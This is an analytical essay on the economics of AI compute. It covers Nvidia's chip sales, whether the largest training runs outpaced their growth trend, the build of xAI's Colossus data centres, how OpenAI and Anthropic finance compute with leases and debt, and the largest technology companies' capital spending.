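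In January 2023, Nvidia held enough inventory, valued at cost, to cover about seven months of sales at that quarter's rate. A year later, its inventory was worth almost the same amount but covered only three months of sales at the new, higher rate.

Prices rose only modestly despite the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the average H100 cost $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Some sellers in China asked up to $69,000 for the local version, but Epoch AI doubts that many buyers paid that much. If a year-long queue raised the average price by only about a tenth, Nvidia must have rationed its chips mainly by deciding who got them first, so a new buyer could not simply outbid everyone else.

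Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, still rose from 63% to 76% in a year. At the old margin, the goods it sold in the quarter to January 2024 would have brought in about $14.5 billion instead of $22.1 billion. Some of the difference probably reflects a shift from gaming chips to more profitable AI chips. The rest is extra money that buyers spent for the same compute.

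### Did the largest training runs jump?

If the surge in chip spending had sped up frontier training, the compute used in the largest runs should have grown faster than its trend of 5× a year. The table uses GPT-4 (March 2023, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) as a baseline because OpenAI trained it before the rush. It compares GPT-4 with the largest known runs of the next two years, using rounded estimates from Epoch AI's model database.

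| Largest known run | Compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since GPT-4 | Jump factor against the 5× trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023: Google's Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5× | 0.8 |
| December 2024: still Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7× | 0.14 |
| February 2025: xAI's Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4.7× | 0.9 |

Frontier training compute did not break upward from its trend. No known model used more compute than Gemini Ultra for more than a year after it, and the frontier fell to about a seventh of the level implied by the trend. Grok 3 then closed nearly all of that gap. Including Grok 4, from July 2025, lowers average growth since GPT-4 to 4× a year.

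These estimates are uncertain, but the error is probably too small to hide a large jump. If the estimated ratio of Grok 3's training compute to GPT-4's is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, growth was between 3.3× and 6.8× a year. If the largest runs had risen above their trend by a factor of 2.4, as chip sales did, one of them would have reached about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2025, three times what Grok 3 used.

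The delay between ordering servers and finishing a model explains the flat stretch in 2024 well. A company that ordered servers in June 2023 and waited 36 to 52 weeks got them between February and June 2024. Installing them could take another three months, based on what the cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025, and training a few months more. That puts the first models from those servers in late 2024 or early 2025. Records of the largest data centres fit this timing. Epoch AI lists a Google site with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s as the largest in August 2024, and an xAI site with the equivalent of 200,000 as the largest by February 2025. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because it would only have postponed the jump, and the training runs of 2025 only returned to the trend.

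The bigger reason is that nobody brought all the new chips together for one training run. Nvidia sold the equivalent of 450,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023. Running together for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, these chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 75 times GPT-4's training compute and about four times what the trend predicted for the end of 2024. No company owned nearly that many in one place. Even Meta, with 150,000 H100s, used at most 16,000 to train its largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B.

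Some of the chips went to new entrants. More than 30 models had reached GPT-4's scale by mid-2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki that draws on Epoch AI's data. The surge allowed many more developers to train large models, though the largest models did not exceed the trend. But final training runs used only a small part of the new compute. Thirty runs the size of GPT-4's would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 40% of the chips from that quarter could have performed in 100 days.

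Most of the compute must therefore have gone to other work. Kress said that customers were using the chips to run language models as well as to train them, and for recommendation engines, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online. Developers also need compute for experiments. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI, less than a tenth of what Nvidia sold during the year. OpenAI's computing capacity then grew about fourfold in each of the next two years, which is much closer to the usual growth in compute for the largest training runs than to the surge in chip sales.

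An undisclosed run could in principle have broken the trend, since OpenAI and Google have not published the compute behind GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, and a developer can train a model without releasing it. But the size of the data centres limits how much compute a secret run could have used. The 80,000-equivalent site, used for 100 days from August 2024, could have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times Gemini Ultra's compute but still slightly below the trend. To get well ahead of the trend, a developer would have had to link several large sites or own one that Epoch AI missed. The public record is thinner for models released after early 2025, so hidden runs are harder to rule out.

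Without the surge in chip spending, the largest training runs would probably have fallen behind their growth trend. Nvidia's sales were almost flat through 2022, at 70,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. At that rate, filling the largest data centre of February 2025 would have taken nearly eight months of Nvidia's entire output. In 2023, customers who wanted chips for purposes other than the largest training runs paid for most of the expansion that kept the trend going.

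## xAI's Colossus and how fast one company can build

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, during the rush for AI chips. Three years later, it was part of Musk's rocket firm, SpaceX, and owned the largest operating AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI estimates that this site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, compared with 1.02 million for the second-largest, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. xAI began with no data centres of its own, so its record is a good test of how much a well-funded newcomer can speed up construction.

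### 100,000 chips in four months

xAI began work on its first site, Colossus 1, at a former Electrolux factory in Memphis on 24 April 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), 25,000 H100s were running by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after work began. xAI gives the time as 122 days, a figure repeated by the investment firm BOND. That is about half the time it takes to build an average American house. Epoch AI puts the cost of this first stage at $5.3 billion.

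xAI saved a lot of time by using an existing building. A data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, and the average wait for power is four years, according to industry figures in Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026). xAI avoided most of the wait for power by bringing in its own generators. According to Epoch AI, mobile gas turbines still seem to have supplied most of the site's electricity in 2025, when xAI trained Grok 4. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 198 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity at the site and another 300 MW from the grid.

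xAI also had a single large block of chips to install. The first 100,000 H100s were less than a quarter of what Nvidia had sold in the last three months of 2023, so one buyer could get that many if Nvidia was willing. But the 122 days don't include the wait for delivery. Server makers were quoting at least 36 weeks in late 2023, so servers arriving in August 2024 had to be on order by early December, months before work on the building began. Unless Nvidia moved xAI up the queue, the time from decision to working cluster was closer to a year.

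Building this fast had drawbacks. Epoch AI cites a turbine permit from July 2025, ten months after the first 100,000 chips were running, and the Southern Environmental Law Center's appeal over the gas permit. In September 2025, xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with larger cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that usable computing power was down by about a quarter until November.

### A gigawatt in about 15 months

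For Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing warehouse. It bought the building and surrounding land, 100 acres in all, for $80 million, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. Land clearing began in February 2025. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 with those in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which draw on chip counts that SpaceX disclosed as it prepared to go public. IT power is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling.

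| Date | Site | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | IT power | Capital cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
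| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |

xAI took nearly eight months to build the first stage of Colossus 2, almost twice as long as the first stage of Colossus 1. It had about 110,000 chips, roughly as many as the earlier stage, but much more computing power because each of the newer chips is about as powerful as two and a half H100s.

According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, measured from the first visible construction until total power, including cooling, reaches one gigawatt. Epoch AI normally assumes that a site like Colossus 2 needs 1.4 times its IT power in total, so it would reach one gigawatt at about 710 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 reached that level between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began, which is roughly ten months faster than usual.

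xAI again found a way to power its site before connecting it to the grid. It put gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get approval sooner. Cleanview puts generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 MW. Musk did not announce a connection to the regional grid, which is to supply almost another gigawatt, until 29 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). The site had been running for 13 months by then.

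Buildings and power equipment are a small part of the total cost. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, a draft of the filing listed the cost of the first two stages of Colossus 2 as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual cost. Epoch AI's total is about $38 million per megawatt, so the $2.7 million figure must exclude the chips. A company could pay twice as much for buildings and generators to finish sooner, and its total cost would rise by less than a tenth.

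### Paying for the chips

xAI could not have paid for this out of its own sales. SpaceX's accounts, which now include xAI's earlier results, show $12.7 billion of AI capital spending in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. The AI business had revenue of only $813 million in the third quarter of that year, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports.

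Mergers with Musk's other companies gave xAI more money to draw on. It acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, as The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports. That profit would have covered only about a third of the year's AI capital spending, and outside investors had to supply much of the rest.

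Capital spending by SpaceX's AI business then rose to $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual pace about five times the 2025 total. SpaceX is aiming for around 13 gigawatts in 2027, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. They think this is possible and have identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, of which 3.6 are under construction. But at Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, 13 gigawatts would cost $350 billion to $490 billion, depending on whether the target includes cooling. That is five to seven times what the AI business now invests in a year. Raising the money looks harder than finding the sites, unless customers or lenders pay for most of the chips.

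### Ahead of normal growth, but not by much

The largest clusters were growing quickly before xAI existed. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they started up:

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5× |
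| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance of each chip | 1.6× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Power needed | 2.0× |

The leading systems owned by companies grew a little faster, at 2.7× a year, and those in the public sector grew more slowly, at 1.9×. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

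When Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s, it was slightly larger than the previous leader, Google's site with the equivalent of 80,000. Six months later it had doubled. If the largest site had grown 2.5× a year from Google's 80,000, it would have reached about 130,000 by then, so xAI was ahead of that trend by a factor of 1.6, or half a year. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle became the largest in June 2025.

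By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was 2.2 times as large as the same trend implied, a lead of nearly 11 months. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has grown faster since August 2024, at 3.3× a year, and Colossus 2 is less than two months ahead of that trend. The faster rate partly reflects xAI's own building, since Colossus 1 set two of the ten records used to calculate it.

The ranking by electrical power is less clear. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW of IT power to Colossus 2's 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. About one in five of its power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order could easily change again.

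### Grok 3 and Grok 4 against the trend

xAI trained its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models at Colossus 1. Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶, and Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Compared with a line growing 5× a year from GPT-4, Grok 3 was about a month behind in February 2025, and Grok 4 was nearly four months behind in July.

Each Grok model's jump factor depends heavily on where the line starts. GPT-4's compute was plausibly 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the table shows the factors for several starting points.

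| Starting point for growth of 5× a year | Grok 3's jump factor | Grok 4's jump factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Grok 3 is above or below the trend depending on the starting point, but it isn't a large jump relative to any of these lines. Grok 4 is always lower relative to the trend than Grok 3, because its compute was only about 25% higher while the trend rose by almost 90%.

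The estimates for the Grok models are uncertain too. Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equal to 200,000 chips running for 51 days, but it had to work from vague statements by xAI. The chips would have had to run at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. At a more ordinary 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

xAI could hardly have jumped far ahead of the trend with Colossus 1, even if it had used every chip. Running 200,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed gives 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that length starting in February 2025 would have finished in late May, when the line from GPT-4 stood at 7 × 10²⁶. xAI's fast construction allowed a two-year-old company to catch up with the frontier, but the site was not large enough to go well beyond it.

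The same is true of Colossus 2. In May 2026, SpaceX said in its filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that xAI was training Grok 5 there. At its November size, the whole site could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days of training a single model. Growth of 5× a year from GPT-4 would reach more than twice that by March 2027. To keep up, even the owner of the largest data centre would need to train for longer or combine several sites.

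### Renting Colossus 1 to a rival

In May 2026, SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. The site then had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026). xAI had taken 15 months to install them. Anthropic expected to have access within the month. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the deal increased its computing power by up to about a quarter.

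SpaceX had compute to spare partly because xAI was using its chips poorly. Weeks before the deal, xAI's utilisation was only 11%, according to ActuIA's *Anthropic rents Colossus 1*. If that means 11% of the chips' peak speed, 200,000 chips were doing the work that 55,000 would do at 40%, a level that a well-run training job might reach. A company can build a cluster quickly and still get little training compute from it.

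Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $6 per H100-equivalent per hour, three times the rental price that Epoch AI used to estimate Grok 4's cost. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. According to a Morningstar article, SpaceX could earn back its investment in under a month, but that seems to count only the buildings and power equipment. Earning back the full $12.9 billion cost of Colossus 1, including chips, would take at least ten months.

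SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use the site to serve Claude's paying subscribers. That can still help with training by freeing chips elsewhere. If Anthropic moved an equal amount of other capacity to a single training run for 100 days, at 40% of peak speed, that capacity would add about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's total.

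The deal is an example of consolidation because it put existing compute under a different user without adding chips to the world's supply. A government could do the same on a larger scale by pooling private clusters. Consolidation can also be reversed quickly. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, less time than xAI needed to get its first 100,000 chips running.

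## OpenAI and Anthropic, buying compute with borrowed and future money

Anthropic could take over Colossus 1 within a month because SpaceX had already paid for the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute in a similar way. They own very little of the hardware they use and mostly rent it over several years, with money they expect to earn later. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts worth $895 billion, about 13 times its yearly revenue at the time. This arrangement has let both companies keep pace with the growth of frontier compute. Whether it could fund a jump ahead of that growth depends on lenders, the few suppliers that guarantee the loans, and customers who can leave at any time.

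### What the two labs spend

Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about 4× a year since 2023, compared with 3× for OpenAI, according to You. Both rates are close to the 3.5× annual growth in frontier training costs.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | about $1.9 billion (projected back at 3× a year) |
| 2024 | about $1.7 billion (interpolated) | about $5 billion for research and development alone |
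| 2025 | about $6.8 billion | about $17 billion |
| 2026 | $5.6 billion in the second quarter, nearly $10 billion in the third | about $50 billion planned |

Anthropic's 2025 figure consists of $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Epoch AI derived both amounts from press reports from before Anthropic published its accounts. OpenAI's 2025 figure is a third of its planned spending for 2026, as in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

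OpenAI has also disclosed that its compute used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.1× a year over those two years. If spending grew 3× a year, that increase would account for 78% of the growth in computing power on a log scale, the same share as for frontier training runs.

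Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 75% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the amount of compute probably rose by less. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion, about half of the bill, went to compute rented at short notice. In a filing quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts.

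Anthropic paid the premium partly because it had been cautious earlier. In December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending. Two months later, he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals. The newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would suffer for it. A lab that reserves too little compute has to rent the rest at a high price, but reserving too much may bankrupt it.

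### Revenue and new shares

Both companies' revenue has grown at least as fast as their compute spending. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to over $40 billion.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17.0 billion. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

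The two companies also raised $268 billion by selling shares in the nine months from March to November 2026, roughly three times what they will spend on compute that year. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion. Anthropic raised another $81 billion in its initial public offering in November. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

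### From plans to working chips

Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. The total was $518 billion in late September, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. A week later, Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion.

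Much of the last increase seems to come from counting more kinds of contract. The first prospectus left the overall total blank, and the new one includes leases as well as purchases. Leases for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners run data centres that Anthropic equips, come to $125.2 billion. But some of the growth was real, as Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that one week. The new total still leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

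Anthropic doesn't have to pay most of this soon. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that it must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion, half the total, by the end of 2030. The rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

OpenAI's spending plans have grown too. In February 2026, it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that some of the difference may be a matter of definition, because the first figure covered only compute. In the July presentation, OpenAI also expected to burn $278 billion of cash over the period, down from the $305 billion it forecast in May. Spending could rise while cash burn fell because partners were paying for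 much of the construction.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments reported | $750 billion (September 2026) | $895 billion (November 2026) |
| Yearly compute bill | about $50 billion | almost $40 billion |
| Compute in use, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 1.2 million H100-equivalents |

The $750 billion comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on press reports.

Stargate has so far built much less than it announced. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced that the venture would spend $500 billion on American data centres in four years. Nearly two years later, its main site, at Abilene, had about a million H100-equivalents. Judging by the cost of Colossus 2, that site represents roughly $35 billion of spending, or 7% of the announced sum, though other sites are under construction.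 OpenAI's data-centre chief left in August 2026 as the company moved away from Stargate and towards leasing from cloud companies, according to Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*.

These commitments are too small to keep compute spending growing at its recent rate. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and a total of $856 billion by the end of 2030, growing steadily, its spending rises only 1.65× a year. At the recent 3× a year, it would use up the whole $856 billion by early 2029. Anthropic would need to spend about $100 billion in the year to September 2027 to keep growing at 4× a year, and it has committed to about 70% of that. Both companies will have to sign more contracts to stay on trend.

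### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding this plan, most of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. About $34.5 billion was for chips and $15.2 billion for the buildings to house them.

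The chips are Google TPUs that need more than a gigawatt of power. Anthropic neither bought them nor borrowed the money itself. The deal works as follows:

1. The financiers set up a company for this one transaction, called AI XPV Platform. Such a company is known as a special purpose vehicle. It has no other business, so lenders know exactly which assets and payments stand behind their loans.
2. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPUs from the vehicle for five years.
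3. Lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, promise the vehicle $34.5 billion on the strength of that lease. Blackstone, another investment firm, and several banks also take part.
4. The vehicle buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. It uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most of what certain lenders have still lost, up to a reported $29 billion.

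Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never gets far ahead of the chips that secure it. Epoch AI expects lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom's risk grows as more chips arrive, then shrinks as Anthropic pays rent.

The debt comes in three portions, or tranches, which differ in who gets paid first:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
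|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

A similar structure pays for the buildings. At five sites, developers set up project companies that borrowed a total of $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

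Under a ten-year lease at the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf has to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent on each one when it is ready. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares. Using five sites also saved time, because the developers already had land and access to power and could all build at once.

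### What the interest rates show

Lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more for the B debt, which Broadcom didn't guarantee, than for the A2 debt, which it did. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most the guarantee could be worth, since A2 lenders also get paid before B lenders. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year.

The gap also gives a rough estimate of how likely lenders thought a default was. If A2 is perfectly safe and B lenders care only about their average return, the gap exactly compensates them for a 2.5% chance each year of losing everything, or 12% over the five-year lease. Real lenders also want to be paid for taking a risk, so they probably thought the chance was smaller. On these numbers, they saw Anthropic as a risky borrower but expected it to pay.

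B lenders could easily lose nearly everything in a default. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying after two years, when the vehicle had repaid two fifths of each tranche. The vehicle would still owe $18 billion on A1 and A2 and $2.7 billion on B. If the chips had lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, they would sell for about $18.1 billion, which would repay the A lenders in full and leave almost nothing for the B lenders. A default during an industry slump would be worse, because other labs might be selling chips too. If the chips sold for half as much, the A lenders would be $9 billion short and Broadcom would have to pay.

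Google's support did not make the building loans especially cheap. Lake Mariner's lenders receive 7.75%, only 0.75 points less than B lenders get without a guarantee. Epoch AI suggests that Lake Mariner's lenders worried about the limits on Google's promise and about construction delays, which a guarantee against a tenant's missed payments doesn't prevent.

### Is money the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's situation in the third quarter of 2026 supports this. It had the money to rent $5 billion of compute at a premium, but lacked enough cheaper capacity that was ready to use. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, twice what it has to pay for compute over the following year. Its share sale then added $81 billion.

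The evidence for longer periods is weaker. Of the nearly $50 billion that Epoch AI traced, lenders risked only $4.5 billion, or 9%, without a guarantee from a much larger company. Broadcom and Google guaranteed the rest, so it shows that lenders trust those two companies.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure to finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI as well as Anthropic by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it would be exposed to as much as $580 billion, less whatever the labs had repaid by then. Lenders would have to judge whether Broadcom could pay. They might accept fewer guarantees once the labs have a record of paying on time, as Epoch AI expects, but that record will take years to build.

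Nvidia considered backing up to $250 billion of commitments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, but cut this to less than $120 billion in August 2026, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The smaller guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts of a planned 8, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). If the original sum was for the whole site, Nvidia's backing per gigawatt barely changed, from about $31 billion to $28 billion, and Nvidia may have preferred to guarantee one phase at a time. Either way, OpenAI can't count on support for the rest of the site until Nvidia or someone else agrees to it.

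### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Broadcom, Google and Nvidia back these projects partly because the projects buy their chips. Some suppliers also invest directly in the labs. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of compute from Amazon. Amazon is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's investment comes back to it as sales.

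Circular deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If a supplier invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $5 billion of sales and the lab reports $5 billion of new investment, but no outside customer has paid for anything. These deals also concentrate risk. In an AI slump, Broadcom would sell fewer chips just as it had to pay for defaulted leases, and Amazon would lose a customer while its shares in that customer fell.

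But suppliers' money covers only a small part of the bill. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion, Anthropic must find at least $75 billion elsewhere to pay Amazon, mostly from customers or other investors. Nvidia's largest proposed investment in OpenAI also shrank, from a $100 billion letter of intent to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). If that stake was part of OpenAI's $122 billion round, one supplier provided a quarter of the money, and the round would count as real demand only if outside investors provided most of the rest.

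Real demand is easier to judge from revenue. Anthropic's $17 billion in one quarter came mainly from people and companies using its models. A little of this money is circular too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's customers as well as its suppliers, investors and competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first.

### If revenue stops growing

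Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of $630 billion in compute contracts, or $441 billion, even if it had no use for the capacity.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's reserves, including the money from its new shares and its credit line, would last until about the summer of 2030. This assumes that revenue stays at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, other cash costs stay near $22 billion, and Anthropic signs no new contracts and spreads its payments evenly within each period. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the reserves would run out in the spring of 2029.

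A slowdown wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic quickly, but it would probably stop the company from expanding. With flat revenue and rising bills, it would have little reason to sign new leases, and lenders would want more than 8.5% to fund them. Compute growth could then fall below its trend, years before anyone missed a payment.

OpenAI depends on future growth too. It expects revenue to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grows at a steady rate, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. That is nearly $100 billion less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute and infrastructure, and staff costs would widen the gap.

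The chips would still be usable after a default. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's lease and rent the TPUs to someone else, perhaps cheaply. The main damage to compute growth would come afterwards, when other labs found it harder to borrow.

### How much training the money could buy

The TPUs in Anthropic's $34.5 billion deal might equal about a million H100s, judging by Colossus 2, which had 1.1 million H100-equivalents on a little under a gigawatt. That would nearly double the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic used all of them for a single 100-day run at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training compute growing 5× a year from Grok 4 would reach about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP by summer 2027, so that run would have a jump factor of only about 0.3. Anthropic will also need many of the chips for customers and experiments.

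To get well ahead of the trend, a lab would need several deals of this size at once, along with enough chips and power to fulfill them. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's bills keep growing 3× and 4× a year, they will total about $1.1 trillion a year in late 2028. AI capex by all companies is now approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a large acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes. The labs could grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, their growth would depend on how much more the cloud companies can build. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, those companies' spending was already on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

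## The largest technology companies' capital spending, 2024 to 2027

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a few much larger companies to build the data centres they rent. The biggest builders, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital spending was flat in 2023, when they paid for AI chips mainly by buying less of other things. It then rose by half in 2024 and by two thirds in 2025, and roughly doubled in 2026 to around $800 billion. This is the largest private surge in AI spending so far. Until 2026 the companies could fund their capital spending from the cash their businesses brought in, but now they also need lenders and outside investors.

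### Doubling in a year

Wachter and Wachter compiled the five companies' capex from their filings and forecasts. The company figures are in billions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
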